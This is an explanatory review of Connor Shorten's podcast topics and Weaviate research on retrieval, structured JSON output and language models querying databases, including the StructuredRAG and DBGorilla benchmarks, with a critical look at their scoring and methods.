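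Hailey Joren's episode that July was more directly about RAG. In *Sufficient Context*, she and her colleagues distinguished documents that are about a question from documents that contain enough to answer it. Shorten writes that this helped him understand the difference between relevant and sufficient results. Duckworth's clip, for example, is highly relevant to the question "Which version of Weaviate introduced replication?", but the passage Shorten quotes doesn't include the version number. Joren and her colleagues found that in such cases even strong models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A better search engine isn't enough if the answer isn't in the collection, so the model also has to recognise when to decline.

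Shorten's remarks about AI in these notes and posts are mostly practical. He called Whisper a game-changer, and in October 2024 he described programming as one of the most impactful uses of AI so far. In 2023 he and Kan discussed whether ChatGPT's answers could replace search results, which have links that a reader can check. They also returned to the octopus from Shorten's 2021 survey, but the Vector Podcast's notes list only the topics they discussed. He takes no position in these sources on the larger dangers of AI.

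By 2026 guests were asking how much a good embedding model still matters. In the episode of 1 March, which Weaviate lists as number 133, Doug Turnbull and Trey Grainger discussed agents that search, read the results, and search again with better terms. A model that reasons well might manage with simple tools such as BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The question is awkward for Weaviate, which sells vector search, although its database has also offered BM25 since version 1.17.

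Episode 142, in August 2026, was about recursive language models. In this method, a program stores a long text outside the model, and the model writes code to search the text and passes pieces of it to new copies of itself. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, who developed the method, reported that it can handle texts up to about 100 times longer than the model could read at once.

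## Research at Weaviate on language models that use databases, from 2024

An agent querying a database has to write its request in a form the database can read. Shorten led two papers at Weaviate, in August 2024 and January 2025, on how well language models do this. Newer models have since replaced all the ones he tested, so the scores don't show how well current models perform.

### Answers that a program can read

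Structured output is usually written in JSON, which pairs names with values. For example, a program might use a model to rate a passage and read the score from {"context_score": 4}. If the model starts its response with "Sure, I can help you with that!", the program fails because the response is no longer valid JSON. Quotation marks around the 4 can also cause a failure, since they turn the number into text and the next step may need to do arithmetic with it.

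In some search systems, a language model writes several search queries, a search engine runs them, and the model writes an answer from the results in a second call. If the program can't read the queries, it has nothing to search for, which can stop the remaining steps.

Shorten, Pierse and colleagues (2024), in *StructuredRAG*, measured how often models got the format right when the prompt merely asked for JSON. They took 56 random Wikipedia entries and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write two questions about each, one that the entry answers and one that it doesn't. A person checked the questions. Each of the six tasks used all 112 questions. Three tasks required a single value, which was an answer, a score, or true or false. The other three required a list of paraphrases, an answer with a confidence score, and a list of answers with confidence scores.

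The team tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and a compressed version of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. They wrote each prompt in two styles, one closer to ordinary language and the other with labelled fields in a fixed order. The average success rate across the 24 combinations of task, model and prompt was 82.55%, with Gemini at 93.4% and Llama at 71.7%. Eleven combinations never failed. Most of the failures involved lists, with success rates of 72.1% for the paraphrases and 67.6% for the answers with confidence scores.

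Shorten and colleagues found no significant difference between the prompt styles overall, but Gemini did better with the ordinary style (100% against 86.8%) and Llama with the labelled one (76.5% against 67.0%). On the list of paraphrases, Llama failed every time with the ordinary prompt, while its average for the task implies a success rate of about 89% with the labelled one, so a developer who tried only one style could easily have misjudged the model.

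They then automated the rewording of the prompt for the list of answers with confidence scores, where Llama had succeeded only 25% of the time with the labelled prompt. In this method, OPRO, GPT-4 proposes new wordings, a program scores each one by how often it produces valid JSON, and GPT-4 uses the scores to propose more. One of the first ten wordings succeeded 100% of the time. However, the team had set aside only 16 examples for testing, and a prompt that fails one time in ten would still pass all 16 about 19% of the time.

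The benchmark measured only format, so a wrong answer in correctly formatted JSON passed. Shorten and colleagues also left out software that enforces the format, because they wanted to test models without it and thought it might slow the models down or interfere with their knowledge. This made sense as a test of following instructions, but developers could already get better results with such software. The paper cites one such tool, DOMINO, which had raised success on a JSON task from 37.6% to 98.8%. A later version of Weaviate's test software, *StructuredRAG*, also checks whether answers are right on tasks with known answers.

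### Valid JSON with wrong values

Format has since become much less of a problem. With OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, for example, a developer can supply a schema that describes the required fields, such as the name, date and participants of a calendar event. According to *ClaimDB* (2026), most major providers now offer something similar, and blocking any output that would break the schema guarantees valid syntax. A valid answer can still be wrong. A model that guesses among three allowed verdicts will always return a valid one, but will be right only about a third of the time.

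The failure from 2024 persists when nothing enforces the format. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), all but the smallest models tested reliably included the requested JSON in their output, but only a few consistently returned only JSON.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on the content of their output as well as its format. Each model received a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4 returned JSON that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its individual values were right, and 46.9% of its answers were fully correct. GLM-4.7 had the highest share of fully correct answers, at 50.8%. Long meeting transcripts were the hardest texts, and no model got more than 23.7% of the values in them right.

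Under the strict marking, "United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American", and so did a correct list in a different order. One sample record requires a free-text explanation, which a model is very unlikely to match word for word. GPT-5.4 scored 86.9% when overlapping words earned partial credit. The team, which works for a company whose own model came sixth, also switched off the models' extended reasoning where it could. For these reasons, the results probably understate what a careful developer could get. They also date from April 2026, so newer models may well do better. Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark*, a later leaderboard for the same test that includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, still shows format scores close to the maximum. The remaining errors are harder to catch because a wrong value in valid JSON doesn't make the program fail.

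Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) later tested whether a strict format makes models reason worse, a claim two of Shorten's podcast guests had disputed. *The Format Tax* reports that six models with downloadable weights did substantially worse. Most of the loss came from requesting the format in the prompt, before any software restricted the words a model could produce. Letting the model reason first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Most of the recent closed models lost little or nothing, so the dispute is largely settled for their users.

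### Turning a question into a database query

Function calling uses structured output to let a language model trigger actions. The developer gives the model a function's name, purpose and arguments. The model replies with the name and a value for each argument it uses, a program runs the function, and the result goes back to the model. A typical example is a weather function that takes a postcode.

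Shorten, Pierse and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Databases with Function Calling*, designed one such function for databases. The obvious approach would be to let the model write SQL, the standard language for database queries, as a single piece of text. They argued against this because SQL differs from one database to another, and because function calling couldn't yet force such a text to be valid. They gave each operation its own argument instead. Their example question asks for the average price of seasonal dishes under $20, grouped by whether they are vegetarian. The model has to choose the Menus collection and fill in four arguments:

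| Part of the question | Operation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal dishes | Search | "seasonal specialties" |
| Under $20 | Filter | price < 20 |
| Average price | Calculation | mean of price |
| Vegetarian or not | Grouping | isVegetarian |

Suppose the search finds a pumpkin soup at $12, a mushroom risotto at $16, oysters at $18 and a venison stew at $24. The filter removes the stew, so the average price is $14 for vegetarian dishes and $18 for the rest. But the search only ranks dishes by how well they match and sets no cutoff for what counts as "seasonal". The average therefore depends on how many results the database keeps, and the function has no argument for setting that number.

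To test the function, the team built a benchmark called DBGorilla, adapting the method behind Gorilla, the model discussed in one of Shorten's 2023 podcast episodes. GPT-4o generated five databases, for a restaurant business, health clinics, courses, travel planning and visual art, each with three collections of records. A query can combine a search, one of three kinds of filter, one of three kinds of calculation and a grouping. Each part is optional, so there are 63 possible combinations, not counting the empty one. GPT-4o wrote one question for each combination in each database, 315 in all.

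| Model | Exactly right | Partial score | Right collection | Made no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.3% | 0.973 | 96.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.7% | 0.952 | 97.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 0.966 | 96.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.2% | 0.956 | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Command R+ | 59.4% | 0.933 | 94.3% | 4.4% |
| Command R7B | 39.1% | 0.887 | 84.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.1% | 0.449 | 46.0% | 54.0% |
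| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1% | 0.894 | 76.8% | 21.9% |

The order of the top four models means little. Claude beat GPT-4o mini by two questions out of 315 but cost about 24 times as much to run ($2.84 against $0.12). Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental release, did badly mainly because it answered more than half the questions without querying the database. When it did query the database, it was exactly right about 81% of the time, compared with 77% for Claude, although the questions it answered without a query may have been harder.

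The clearest weakness was in text filters. Claude and GPT-4o both got 87.5% of the queries with a true-or-false filter exactly right, but only 46.25% and 37.5%, respectively, of those with a text filter. Shorten and colleagues attributed this to models confusing text filters with searches. A request for restaurants with "Cafe" in their name needs a filter, which tests each name and gives a yes or no, while a request for somewhere cosy needs a search. A request for "Italian restaurants" could reasonably use either, since the restaurant records have a description but no field for cuisine, so some of these errors may be due to ambiguous questions.

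### Checking the scores

Exact matching can reject a query that would return the right result. For example, the function accepts both "isVegetarian = true" and "isVegetarian ≠ false", which select the same dishes if every dish has a value, but exact matching treats them as different. Shorten and colleagues defend exact matching by saying that they designed each question to target one particular combination of operations. They also used two less strict measures.

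The first is the partial score in the table. The right collection earns 40%, and the search, filter, calculation and grouping earn 15% each:

$$\text{score} = c\,\big(0.40 + 0.15\,(s + f + a + g)\big)$$

Each letter is 1 if that part is right and 0 if it isn't. One wrong part lowers the score to 0.85, and the wrong collection (c = 0) lowers it to 0. A part also counts as right if neither the model's query nor the answer key uses it. The average question needs only about 2.5 of the four parts, so a model that picked the right collection and did nothing else would score about 0.62. Claude's 0.973, which the paper describes as nearly perfect, is therefore less impressive than it looks.

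The team also seems to have averaged these scores incorrectly. By the paper's rules, a model that makes no call gets zero. Llama chose the right collection for 76.8% of the questions, so its average can't be higher than 0.768, yet the table gives 0.894. Llama's average probably leaves out the questions where it made no call, while the average for Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to include such questions.

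For the second measure, a language model ranked the eight queries for each question. It ranked GPT-4o mini first 29% of the time and Claude only 4.5%, even though Claude had the most exact matches. Shorten and colleagues suggest that the ranking may reflect readability and clarity as well as correctness. Some of their published examples suggest that the judge was simply unreliable. For a question about museums open today, the judge wrote that every model except Llama had used the filter correctly, but it still ranked Claude seventh. For another question, it praised an operation that is wrong according to the answer key.

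GPT-4o wrote the test questions and was also one of the models tested, which could have given it an advantage. Any advantage was probably small, because the team had a language model review the questions and then checked them by hand, and GPT-4o came only third. I worry more about whether the questions were realistic. GPT-4o wrote each one to require every chosen operation, whereas a customer looking for food is more likely to ask for "something cheap and veggie".

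Ten of the twelve authors worked for Weaviate, which benefits if people believe that language models can use databases well. The authors called the top four models "highly effective", although each got more than a quarter of the queries wrong by their main measure. They published their code and results, so others can check the work. But they didn't test the obvious alternative, models writing SQL, on the same questions, so the paper can't show that their function works better.

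### From the benchmark to a product

Weaviate introduced its Query Agent product in March 2025, two months after the paper. It does much the same job. According to Weaviate's *Query Agent*, a user asks a question in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the collections, filters and kinds of search. By August 2026 Shorten was testing the agent and signing his posts as a "Product Researcher".

His post that month, *Scaling Test-Time Compute in Search Mode*, covers a mode that returns documents instead of a written answer. It compares three levels of effort with Weaviate's ordinary search, which combines embeddings with keywords. At higher effort, the agent spends longer splitting up the question and re-ranking the results. On difficult biology questions from the BRIGHT benchmark, the highest level raised the score from 13.0 to 57.5 on a 100-point scale that gives more credit for relevant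 documents near the top. On easier collections, medium effort gave most of the gain.

The 13.0 is a low starting point. Weaviate's *Search Mode Benchmarking*, a company post from September 2025, cites 30.6 as the best biology score in the original BRIGHT paper. The post reports that Search Mode scored 13.4 points higher, but its table lists a score of 40, which is only about 9 points higher. Still, 57.5 is a large improvement over 30.6. Both posts report scores for the documents the agent finds. Shorten also describes how the agent turns "under $70" into a price filter, the kind of step DBGorilla tested, but he gives no score for it.

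One of the eight benchmarks in the 2026 post, *IRPAPERS*, is Shorten's own (Shorten, Skaburskas and colleagues, 2026). It tests whether a system that searches scientific papers should use images of the pages or transcribed text. Shorten and his colleagues collected 3,230 pages from 166 papers on search and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 180 questions, each about a single page. With freely available models, text search put the right page first 46% of the time and image search 43%, a difference of about four questions, which hardly matters. The two methods often failed on different questions, and combining them reached 49%. A commercial image model from Cohere did best, at 58%.

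Text had a clearer advantage when a model had to answer the question. With five retrieved pages, the model answered 82% of questions correctly from text and 71% from images. With only the page that the question came from, it answered 74% correctly from text and 68% from images, so the extra pages helped. Shorten and colleagues conclude that related pages often supply useful context. Some may also contain the answer, since the model answered 39% of questions correctly when given only the highest-ranked wrong page as text, compared with 16% when given no page.
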